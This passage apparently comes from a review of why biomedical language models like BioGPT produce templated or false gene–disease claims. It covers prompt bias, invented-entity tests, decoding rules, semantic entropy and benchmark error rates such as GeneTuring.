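The first term on the right is how often each disease completes the stock sentence, whatever the gene. K is a factor that adjusts this frequency for what the model has learned about this gene. It is above 1 if the gene makes the disease a more likely completion, below 1 if less likely, and exactly 1 if the gene makes no difference. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

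The formula is Bayes' rule, with K equal to P(gene | disease, template) divided by P(gene | template). The conjecture is that K stays close to 1 for genes the training text rarely mentions.

Suppose there are only four diseases. In each gene's column, the factor K comes first and the resulting probability second:

| Disease | Template alone | CACNA1C | Obscure gene A | Obscure gene B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
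| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.1 → 0.04 | 1.05 → 0.42 | 0.95 → 0.38 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.35 | 0.2 → 0.07 | 1.0 → 0.35 | 1.05 → 0.37 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.24 | 2 → 0.48 | 0.9 → 0.22 | 1.0 → 0.24 |
| Timothy syndrome | 0.01 | 41 → 0.41 | 1.4 → 0.01 | 1.25 → 0.01 |

For CACNA1C, the factor raises the probability of Timothy syndrome from 1% to 41%. Genes A and B have different factors, but these are too weak to change the order of the diseases. If the decoding rule always takes the most probable ending, the model will link both genes, and hundreds of other obscure genes, to breast cancer.

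A model can give more weight to the wrong disease even when it has learned something correct. Suppose gene A causes a rare disease whose template probability is 0.01, and a single abstract has raised the disease's factor to 10. The rare disease then has a weight of 0.10, far below the 0.40 for breast cancer. Its factor would have to exceed 40 before its weight was higher than breast cancer's.

We can test the conjecture by removing the gene from the prompt. If K is close to 1 for obscure genes, the model's answers should barely change. Measurements of prompt bias test for this.

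Not every error fits this explanation. If BioGPT confused apricitabine with decitabine because their names are similar, its factor was far from 1 but favoured the wrong disease.

Some evidence from outside biomedicine is consistent with the idea that a model can get a sentence's template right but fill in the wrong details. *HalluEntity* (2025) reports that in biographies written by ChatGPT, 18.2% of words outside named entities were wrong, while the rate for named entities often exceeded 30%. Names of people were an exception at 13.4%, probably because the prompt had supplied the name of the biography's subject. This pattern doesn't confirm the template explanation, because it would look much the same if the model simply found named entities harder than other words.

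### Rare names and unknown names

Several studies have found that models invent more about a subject the less often it appears in their training text. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews this work and adds a test with concepts that do not exist. Models treated these much as they treated rare real concepts. Using nonexistent concepts avoids the need to look up correct answers, which is often impossible to do at scale for obscure terms.

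Researchers have also looked inside models for a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once.

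Some signals were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the strongest known-name signal, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name one.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether changing the signals affected the answers. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal had a weaker effect overall, but in one example it made the model produce invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to answer a question about.

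The unknown-name signal also weakened the part of the model that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the sentence. If the same happens with gene names, K could end up near 1 because the template would have more influence than the gene. This is speculation, since the experiments did not include genes, but they do suggest that a model like BioGPT could detect that a name is unfamiliar and still complete the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in Gemma before chat training, but it was the chat version that used them to refuse.

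Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declines to answer by default and that recognising a name switches off this refusal. A half-familiar name might therefore switch it off even when the model can't recall any facts about that name. Gene symbols could be especially prone to this, because a symbol may appear in long gene lists in many papers that say little about what the gene does. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as a biased sample.

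A model can also answer a question despite an internal signal that the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an "I don't know". The difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the scores partly distinguished these from answerable ones. But the scores still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%.

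Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers increased the model's tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduced it, but often not enough to reverse it. A small separate program trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at determining whether to answer.

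## Experiments that change the prompt or the choice of words

In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) removed the subject from the prompts they gave to models trained on PubMed. Other researchers have changed the words around the subject, or changed only the decoding rule.

### Removing the subject

Sung and colleagues gathered 49,036 facts from three biomedical databases in a collection called BioLAMA. Each fact links a subject to one or more correct answers through one of 36 relations. With help from domain experts, they wrote a sentence for each relation, such as "Gene X is associated with diseases such as Y". They replaced X with the subject, and the model had to fill in Y.

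The experiments tested one general model, BERT, and two models trained on PubMed, BioBERT and Bio-LM. All three fill in blanks in a sentence, whereas BioGPT generates text from left to right, so the results apply to BioGPT only by analogy.

Bio-LM did best. With prompts that a program had tuned on example facts, its first answer was correct 7.28% of the time, and its first five answers included a correct one 18.51% of the time. For two of the three databases, always giving the most common answer would have been correct more often than Bio-LM's first answer.

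Gene–disease facts were harder than average. With the gene sentence quoted above, Bio-LM's first five answers included a correct disease 7.4% of the time. Plain wording did slightly better, at 8.3%, even though tuning raised the average over all relations from 14.03% to 18.51%.

The answers were also repetitive. One sentence read "X results in increased activity of Y protein". Bio-LM filled it in as follows for two pesticides, a laboratory reagent and a blue dye:

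| Chemical | Bio-LM's first five answers |
| --- | --- |
| Dieldrin | ESR1, NR1I2, NR3C1, CASP1, PPARγ |
| Isofenphos | ESR1, NR1I2, PPARγ, CYP1A2, CDKN1A1 |
| Dithiothreitol | ESR1, NR1I2, NR3C1, NR1I1, CASP1 |
| Indigo carmine | ESR1, NR1I2, CYP1A2, NR3C1, CASP1 |

ESR1, an oestrogen receptor, comes first in all four lists. Only two of the lists contain a correct protein, so almost the same answer counted as a success for some chemicals and a failure for others.

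The same thing happened with diseases. When given the prompt "X exposure is associated with significant increases in diseases such as Y", Bio-LM ranked hypertension first for normetanephrine (a breakdown product of a stress hormone), vitamin K1 and two antibiotics. For three of the four substances, it listed the same five diseases in different orders.

But the model's answers did depend on the subject for some prompts. When the prompt was about a standard treatment, Bio-LM listed mostly antivirals for influenza and antibiotics for Haverhill fever, a bacterial infection.

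To measure the repetition, Sung and colleagues calculated how often each answer came first for each relation when the prompt included the subject. If "pain" came first for 20 of 100 diseases, it scored 20%. They also masked the subject and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. Prompt bias is the correlation between these frequencies and probabilities, and it was above 0.6 for all the language models.

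Even a perfect model could score 1 on this measure. Suppose the correct answer is "headache" for 60 diseases and "fever" for 40, and the model gets them all right. With the subject masked, its best estimate is 60% headache and 40% fever, so the two sets match exactly. The near-identical lists and the low accuracy are therefore better evidence of templated answers than the correlation. The correlation also pools well-known and obscure subjects, while the conjecture about templates is mainly about the obscure ones.

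A model that gives a wrong answer to one wording may still have learned something about the fact. In *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out that results change when the prompt uses an equivalent wording or a different name for the same thing. They placed passages from papers and health records before BioLAMA-style prompts, adding one candidate answer at a time, and observed how the model's ranking changed.

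When the new text contained a correct answer, that answer rose an average of 10.6 places in Bio-LM's ranking, compared with 3.8 places for an incorrect answer. Bio-LM was therefore partly copying from the text, but the larger rise for correct answers suggests that it had learned more than its top-five score indicates. The rise for incorrect answers also suggests a risk in prompting, because merely mentioning a suspected disease may make the model more likely to name it.

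### Ten compounds in fifteen prompts

In *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) tested 11 text-generating models, including BioGPT. They put each of ten chemical compounds that fungi produce, half of them antibiotics, into 15 prompts. Four prompts called for a definition of the compound and 11 for the name of a fungus that makes it. This gave 1,650 outputs.

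Two expert reviewers scored the outputs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They checked whether each output was fluent and relevant, then whether it was true, and finally whether it was specific to the compound. BioGPT's scores for definitions depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Fluent and relevant | True | True and specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The name alone, or the name and "is" | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
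| The name and "is a compound" or "is a substance" | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The extra words made true definitions more common, but most of the true ones were uninformative. Wysocka and colleagues describe a universal definition that BioGPT gave regardless of the compound. In their examples, alternariol is "a compound with a wide range of biological activities", and flavasperone has a wide range of "pharmacological properties". The reviewers accepted both as true but rejected the claims that verrucarin A and fumitremorgin C each have "a unique structure". Like BioGPT's sentence about JAK-3, these definitions would fit hundreds of other names.

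Aphidicolin was an exception. BioGPT correctly wrote that the compound blocks DNA replication by inhibiting a DNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA. A PubMed search for aphidicolin returns about 2,500 results, the second-highest count among the ten compounds, so the model had plenty of text to learn from. But ergosterol has about 6,000 results, and BioGPT still gave it a stock definition in response to one prompt.

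Replacing "compound" with "substance" changed the kind of error. After "is a compound", five of the ten definitions were true, though only one of those was specific. After "is a substance", only two were true, and BioGPT wrongly attributed five of the compounds to fungi. It wrote that ergosterol comes from "Ergoderma lucidum", a fungus that does not exist; the real name is *Ganoderma lucidum*.

BioGPT defaulted to one answer most clearly on the 11 fungus prompts. It named a fungus in 57 of 110 outputs, and 45 of the 57 were *Aspergillus*, a common mould. Wysocka and colleagues count 11 of the 45 as correct in their text and 13 in a detailed table, so more than two-thirds were wrong by either count. The database they used lists *Aspergillus* species as producing only three of the ten compounds. They attribute the bias to the training text, since *Aspergillus* appears in almost 60,000 PubMed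 references.

BioGPT-Large, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same abstracts, relied on this default much less. It named *Aspergillus* in 20 of its 74 fungus answers and was right in 13 of them. For GPT-4, it was 15 out of 21. The results from the two BioGPT models suggest that increasing model size can reduce reliance on a template even when the training text stays the same, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and ten compounds.

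Some errors occurred because the subject of the prompt, rather than a popular default, had too much influence on the answer. Among GPT-3's incorrect answers, 39.3% contained a fungus name apparently built from the compound's name. For example, it attributed myriocin to "Streptomyces myriocin", which does not exist, and *Streptomyces* is a genus of bacteria, not fungi. Similarly, in BioLAMA, Bio-LM's suggestions for BALT lymphoma included a "BALT gene", but BALT is an abbreviation for a type of lung tissue.

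Rewording the prompt can't reliably prevent such errors, because users can't tell which wording works without already knowing the answer. For nine of the ten compounds, at least one of the 11 prompts led BioGPT-Large to name a correct fungus, but no single prompt did so for more than six.

### What has been tried with genes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that prompts a text-writing biomedical model with the same sentence for hundreds of different genes and counts how often the model names each disease. Nobody seems to have tried invented gene symbols either. BioLAMA came closest by using the same sentence for hundreds of genes, but it tested models that fill in blanks rather than write text, and its published gene–disease results are accuracy scores, which don't show which diseases the models favoured.

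Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, studied the reverse task, from symptoms to genes. They described patients with diagnosed genetic diseases to GPT-4 and other assistants and asked for a list of 10 or 50 genes to test. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4's list of 10 included the right gene 13.9% of the time.

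GPT-4 put FOXG1, a gene linked to a severe developmental disorder, in its top ten in 22.1% of experiments, although it was never the correct gene. Some of these suggestions may have been reasonable, since many rare diseases share symptoms such as seizures and delayed development. The models also tended to name heavily cited genes such as BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN. The prompts may have contributed to the BRCA1 suggestions, because each included a sample answer containing "BRAC2" and "BRAC1", apparently misspellings of BRCA2 and BRCA1.

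Kim and colleagues compared four prompts, which varied in whether they assigned the model the role of a genetic counsellor and whether they told it to rely on its trained knowledge. The more elaborate prompts produced a full list more often, especially with smaller models, but their output also broke the requested format more often. Adding worked examples did not improve accuracy.

The order of the genes in a prompt can affect the result. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* describes a test in which an assistant ranked candidate genes supplied by the user. Genes that came later in the prompt tended to rank lower, whether or not they caused the disease. Genes with more entries in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, tended to rank higher.

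*The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* reports that models were less likely to drop genes from the supplied list or add new ones when researchers described symptoms with standard terms instead of free text. This makes the list more complete, but a model can still give a false reason for ranking a gene highly.

Part of the apparent bias towards familiar answers in one multiple-choice experiment follows from the experiment's design. In one condition of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), all three wrong answers were more popular than the right one. The correlation between being correct and choosing a popular answer was negative in every model family, ranging from −0.76 to −0.95. But a model that chose at random would also tend to produce a negative correlation, because the correct answer was always the least popular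 option. Researchers could measure the bias better by comparing accuracy on the same questions with popular and with obscure wrong answers.

### Questions that assume the answer exists

Invented diseases offer a cleaner test because any description of one is unsupported. *PhantomBench* includes 1,626 invented disease names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", which Jung and Gonen made by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names with no match in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

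Jung and Gonen found that six widely used models failed to abstain about twice as often when a question assumed that an invented term or name existed. The rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether it existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. These averages cover the whole benchmark, which also includes invented events and places.

The table gives the percentage of responses in which a model failed to abstain, for a smaller set of invented medical, scientific and legal terms:

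| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2 | 41 | 44 |

The column headings are typical wordings; the researchers used several for each type of question. The prompt "Gene X is associated with" resembles the questions about meaning and place because it presupposes an association. Judging by these figures, a yes-or-no question about whether any link is known would be safer.

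Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were good at recognising that a term did not exist when asked directly. On the other questions, they generally did worse than models that answer at once. But GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning, as the last two rows show. The comparison excludes runs in which the model reached its token limit before answering, which happened more often at the higher reasoning setting.

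Biomedical training also had mixed effects. When asked about invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B failed to abstain 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model, Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model, at 76% compared with 67%. Biomedical training is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will abstain when asked about an unknown disease.

The models that abstained most often on invented terms, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more often on common real ones. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% still contained false or invented information about related subjects.

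Explicitly allowing a model to abstain doesn't always help. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested three prompts on invented microbe names. The shortest had no instruction about unknown species. The other two required the answer "NA" for a name the model did not recognise, and the longest also defined each level of knowledge with figures, such as fewer than ten scientific articles.

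Larger models such as GPT-4 wrongly accepted at most 1.5% of the names, whichever prompt they were given. The small llama-3-8b-instruct accepted 98% with the shortest prompt and 97.5% with the second, so the instruction made almost no difference. The longest prompt lowered the rate to 74%.

*PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software for AI agents that design changes to genomes. Some of the numbers these agents need can come only from a computational tool, and the paper similarly concludes that whether a written instruction not to invent them works depends on the model. It also proposes a test that other fields could use, in which researchers list the quantities that need a tool, take the tool away and record what the model states anyway.

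Clearer prompts still reduce errors on average. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports error rates of 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It tested older open models on general subjects, so the size of the effect may differ for gene claims. The newest models in *PhantomBench* and the microbe test date from 2025, so the best assistants of late 2026 may do better.

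### Greedy choice, beam search and sampling

A model's output also depends on the decoding rule. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "Variants in gene X are associated with", and the correct ending is Leigh syndrome, a rare disorder of energy production in cells. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

The model gives "increased" a probability of 0.40, "breast" 0.35, "bipolar" 0.17 and "Leigh" 0.08. The most likely next word after "increased" is "risk", at 0.50, and after "breast" it is "cancer", at 0.98. The only possible next word is "disorder" after "bipolar" and "syndrome" after "Leigh".

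Greedy choice takes the most probable word at every step. It selects "increased" and then "risk", which together have a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The model still has to choose a disease, and that choice now depends on a longer stock phrase.

Beam search compares the total probabilities of several partial texts. With five beams, as in BioGPT's published passages, it keeps all four openings after the first step. After the second, "breast cancer" has the highest total probability at 0.35 × 0.98 = 0.34, followed by "increased risk" at 0.20, "bipolar disorder" at 0.17 and "Leigh syndrome" at 0.08. The "breast cancer" text is false, although it is more probable than the text that greedy choice produced.

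Sampling draws the next word at random, according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, can adjust them first:

new probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 increases the advantage of the likely words, and a temperature above 1 reduces it. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice. Nucleus sampling instead discards the unlikely words. It keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit, such as 0.9, and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, these settings have the following effects on the first word:

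| First word | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, limit 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| increased | 40% | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| breast | 35% | 39% | 31% | 38% |
| bipolar | 17% | 9% | 21% | 18% |
| Leigh | 8% | 2% | 15% | 0% |

No setting makes the correct disease the most likely choice, because none adds information about the gene. A high temperature produces "Leigh" more often, but a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell that sample from the others. Nucleus sampling removes "Leigh" because the combined probability of the other three words already exceeds the limit.

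Greedy choice and beam search also tend to produce repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had a large version of GPT-2 continue passages of web text. About 74% of the greedy continuations and 29% of those from beam search got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with fewer than 1% of those from nucleus sampling. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

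BioGPT's beam-search passages contain milder repetition. The passage on bicalutamide uses the phrase "ineligible for docetaxel chemotherapy" three times. The passage on hydroxychloroquine repeats its false claim of European approval, changing only the month. Luo and colleagues did not publish the same passages with random sampling, so we can't tell how much of the repetition beam search caused.

Reducing repetition can increase factual errors. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared generated text with Wikipedia and found that nucleus sampling produced more varied text than greedy decoding but more factual errors. They suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence, where the earlier words leave fewer correct options, so their method reduces randomness as each sentence goes on. This seems relevant to gene–disease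 claims, because the disease usually comes at the end of the sentence, but their tests covered general subjects.

### When repeated answers disagree

Random sampling lets a user check an answer by running the same prompt several times and comparing the responses. *The model student* gives an example from a test of GPT-4 on graduate biomedical exams. When asked to describe a figure from a particular paper, GPT-4 described one that did not exist. The researchers repeated the request 24 times. Nine responses again described invented figures, which differed from one another, and the rest asked for a description of the figure or said the model couldn't provide one. A reader who saw several of these responses would have good reason to distrust them all.

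Counting different wordings would raise too many alarms, because "breast cancer" and "mammary carcinoma" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here c runs over the groups, and p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose that of ten answers, five read "breast cancer", three read "carcinoma of the breast" and two read "mammary carcinoma". All ten fall into one group, so H is zero. If five instead name breast cancer, three name bipolar disorder and two name Leigh syndrome, H is 1.03.

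Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to each question and used a language model to decide whether two answers implied each other. One of their five question sets, BioASQ, consists of biomedical questions. On average, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and it would be 50% for guessing.

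Semantic entropy is harder to apply to genes linked to several diseases. With the invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate templates, it would be nearly the same for CACNA1C (1.03) and the obscure gene A (1.11), although CACNA1C has two well-supported answers, schizophrenia and Timothy syndrome, and gene A has none. A question about a single gene and a single disease would avoid this problem, because it has only one right answer.

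Agreement between answers is also weaker evidence than it appears. Every run of a prompt uses the same learned probabilities, so a wrong answer with a high probability will appear in most of the samples. BioGPT's bias towards *Aspergillus* is an example. Wysocka and colleagues used greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt would normally give the same answer, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues ran each experiment three times at a temperature of zero, which makes the output more repeatable but can't correct a bias towards FOXG1. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to errors that vary at random between answers, and exclude those a model makes consistently.

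Changing the prompt between runs is a stronger test, but a model can pass it even if its answers depend little on the subject. In BioLAMA, Sung and colleagues replaced subjects with their synonyms and measured how much the accuracy varied. BERT's accuracy varied least, but BERT also had the highest prompt bias, so its apparent consistency came from giving similar answers whatever the subject was.

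Comparing different models can expose errors specific to one of them, but models trained on the same literature may share other errors. Hamed and Rocha (2026) call a check of this kind "self-consistency" in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*. They had four ChatGPT models write simulated abstracts, then searched these for associations that ChatGPT had generated separately. Only 1.5% of the disease–gene pairs appeared in GPT-4o's abstracts and 3.7% in GPT-4o-mini's.

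Hamed and Rocha warn against reading the low figures as model failure, because about a thousand abstracts can cover only a small share of the possible pairs. They suggest that a pair produced by several models is probably grounded in the training data. This is a reasonable inference about the pair's origin, but the training data could have contained a disputed claim or merely mentioned the gene and the disease together.

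## How often experts and benchmarks find gene statements wrong

Published error rates for statements about genes range from about one sentence in eight to nearly every answer. Much of this variation is because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

### BioGPT on GeneTuring

Shang and colleagues built the GeneTuring test from 16 tasks of 100 questions each. They collected three answers per question from each of ten systems and scored all 48,000 answers by hand. Most systems were asked each question three times, but BioGPT and BioMedLM, a similar model trained on biomedical papers, were asked once, and the researchers took the three top-ranked outputs.

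The gene–disease task covered 100 diseases drawn at random from OMIM. For each one, BioGPT had to complete a sentence that began "The name of the gene related to" and gave the disease. The score is the share of OMIM's genes for that disease that appear in the answer, so a model that names one gene out of two gets 0.5. Wrong genes don't lower the score, so a model that lists the right gene along with nine wrong ones gets full marks, although most of its claims may be unsupported.

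The table gives scores from the first version of GeneTuring, which had 50 questions per task. In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) compiled the scores for nine tasks related to the databases of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) and added scores for their own system, GeneGPT, which can query those databases. New Bing, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, could read web pages.

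| Task | BioGPT | BioMedLM | GPT-3 | New Bing | GeneGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official symbol for a gene's other name | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Official symbol for a database identifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gene linked to a DNA variant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome of a variant | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
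| Genes related to a disease | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Does the gene code for a protein? | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Place of a DNA sequence in the human genome | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Species of a DNA sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

BioGPT scored 0.02 on the gene–disease task, which is equivalent to finding all the genes for one disease out of 50. A low score could mean that the model named the wrong genes or that it didn't answer the question. Its score of 0.18 on the yes-or-no task is ambiguous in the same way. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so either many of BioGPT's outputs were not answers, or it kept giving the same wrong answer.

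For the 2025 version of GeneTuring, scorers decided whether each output addressed the question, whether the model responded that it couldn't answer, and whether a definite answer was right. In an invented example of 100 outputs, 50 don't address the question, 10 state that the model can't answer, 30 are wrong and 10 are right. Shang and colleagues calculate accuracy over all the questions, which gives 10%. They calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the 30 wrong answers by the 50 outputs that addressed the question, which gives 60%. Only 30% of all the outputs are false answers, so inferring 90% from the accuracy would overestimate their number threefold.

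BioGPT and BioMedLM often gave outputs that didn't address the question, which Shang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited capacity and their reliance on completing sentences. The models' low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of false claims than it appears. Outputs that don't address the question can still contain false claims, but the scorers didn't grade those outputs.

The assistants interpreted nearly every question correctly, so most of their errors were wrong answers. When asked to convert a database identifier into a gene symbol, GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time without web access and right 99% of the time with it. Models rarely responded that they couldn't do this task, though they often gave that response when asked to place a DNA sequence.

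### What database access changed

With two worked examples of database queries in its prompt, GeneGPT averaged 0.83, compared with 0.04 for BioGPT and 0.08 for BioMedLM. Its underlying model, OpenAI's Codex, writes a query as a web address, followed by an arrow. At the arrow, a program stops the model, sends the query to NCBI, pastes the result into the text and lets the model continue.

Database access accounts for only part of the difference, because Codex is also a much larger model than BioGPT. GPT-3, which is closer to Codex, averaged 0.16. But Codex's own knowledge probably contributed little, because the system failed on every task when Jin and colleagues replaced the worked examples with written documentation.

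Shang and colleagues made SeqSnap by connecting GPT-4o to NCBI's databases. Comparing it with GPT-4o alone is fairer because both use the same model. SeqSnap placed every variant on the right chromosome, while GPT-4o alone got almost all of them wrong.

The benefit was smaller for gene–disease questions. New Bing scored 0.84 on these by searching the web, while GeneGPT scored 0.66 with two worked examples and 0.76 with four. Jin and colleagues traced 15 of GeneGPT's 20 errors on this task to querying the wrong database (for instance, NCBI's gene database instead of OMIM) or none at all. Only three came from correct queries that returned no answer.

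The answer key also came from OMIM, so GeneGPT was partly looking up the expected answers. The benchmark fairly tests whether a system can find a record, but not whether the record is right. OMIM lists CACNA1C under Brugada syndrome 3, so a model that named the gene for that disease would get full marks even though ClinGen disputes the link.

### GPT-4's explanations, sentence by sentence

Many experiments produce a list of genes that behave alike, and biologists must then work out what the genes have in common. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, had GPT-4 name the shared function, explain it in a short essay and rate its confidence. The model had no sources to consult.

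Four scientists reviewed 403 sentences from the essays on 20 gene sets. They looked up simple statements in NCBI's gene entries, searched PubMed for the rest, and gave up after about ten minutes. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence for every fact in it.

By this standard, 354 sentences (88%) passed. Of the 49 that failed, 15 put a gene in the wrong functional category and 34 speculated about what a gene does. In one of the 15, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 is involved in regulating the cell cycle and apoptosis, a form of cell death. But according to Hu and colleagues, the gene's product helps mark other proteins with a tag called ubiquitin, and has a role in fat-cell formation and obesity. Authors attribute roles in the cell cycle and apoptosis to many genes, so this could be a templated claim, though one sentence isn't enough to tell.

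One speculative statement is that REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes", meaning the movement of material around the cell in small sacs. The reviewers found no evidence for or against this. The 12% of sentences that failed are therefore unsupported, but we can't tell from the review how many are false. Even the WDTC1 sentence could be true, since a protein can have several roles.

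Hu and colleagues took the 20 sets from a collection of 300, and GPT-4 had declined to name a function for 165 of the 300. The 88% figure may not hold for sets that give the model less information.

They also gave five models sets of genes picked at random, to test how the models respond when there is no shared function to find. GPT-4 named no shared function for 87% of these sets. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, often stated with confidence that one existed.

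A separate GPT-4 process searched PubMed and attached 489 citations to the reviewed sentences. In 383 cases, the cited paper's title or abstract clearly supported the sentence. The full papers might have contained the evidence for the other 106, but the reviewers did not check them systematically.

### Well-studied and little-studied genes

If models fall back on templates when they know little about a gene, they should do worse on genes that few papers mention. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that a program generated from NCBI's records and other databases. The full set has more than 540,000 questions about more than 190,000 human genes. They ran 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions, and repeated the multiple-choice ones with the correct option in each position, in case a model favoured the first or last.

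The comparison used genes whose symbols begin with "LOC" as its little-studied genes. LOC is a provisional label for predicted genes that have no standard symbol yet, and few papers mention these genes. Models were substantially less accurate on LOC genes than on the others in all three tasks.

This fits the template explanation, but the two groups differ in more than the number of papers. An ordinary gene symbol often abbreviates a description of the gene, which helps a model guess, while a LOC symbol ends in an arbitrary number. A better test would compare ordinary symbols that have many papers with ordinary symbols that have few.

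Huang and colleagues measured hallucination with multiple-choice questions about gene synonyms and chromosome locations that the databases leave blank. The correct choice was "no right answer", and they counted any other choice as a hallucination. Larger and newer models generally did better than smaller or older models in the same family, and GPT-4o did best among the leading models. Most models answered correctly more often when the missing entry was a synonym than when it was a location. These errors are unsupported but not necessarily false, because a gene with no recorded location still has one, and a guess could be right.

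Giving the models relevant abstracts did not reliably help. When Huang and colleagues asked for a gene's functions in terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes, abstracts made the answers less complete and raised the hallucination rate. But the rate includes any phrase a program couldn't match to an official term, so a correct description in non-standard words counts as a hallucination.

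One of their examples is the gene SHOC2, which NCBI's summary links to a rare inherited disorder, Noonan-like syndrome with loose anagen hair. GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek each wrote one summary without abstracts and one with them. With the abstracts, both models added a reference to cancer that may well be accurate, but none of the four summaries mentioned the inherited disorder.

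None of the eight tasks is directly about diseases, so the benchmark can't provide an error rate for gene–disease claims. The newest models it covers, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025, and stronger assistants have come out since. GPT-5 had the highest average, 61.9 out of 100, but scored slightly below the older GPT-4o on chromosome locations (53.5 versus 56.2).

### Does biomedical training help?

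The simplest argument that training on biomedical text helps is BioGPT's advantage over GPT-2, because the two models share a design. Luo and colleagues found that BioGPT wrote relevant text about drugs whose names GPT-2 didn't recognise. But the models' accuracy barely differed on GeneTuring's gene–disease task, where GPT-2 scored 0.00 and BioGPT 0.02, a difference of one disease in 50.

Wysocka and colleagues tested 11 models on fungal compounds and also concluded that specialisation helps. But factual accuracy improved with specialisation, model size and human feedback together, and 11 models are too few to separate the three effects.

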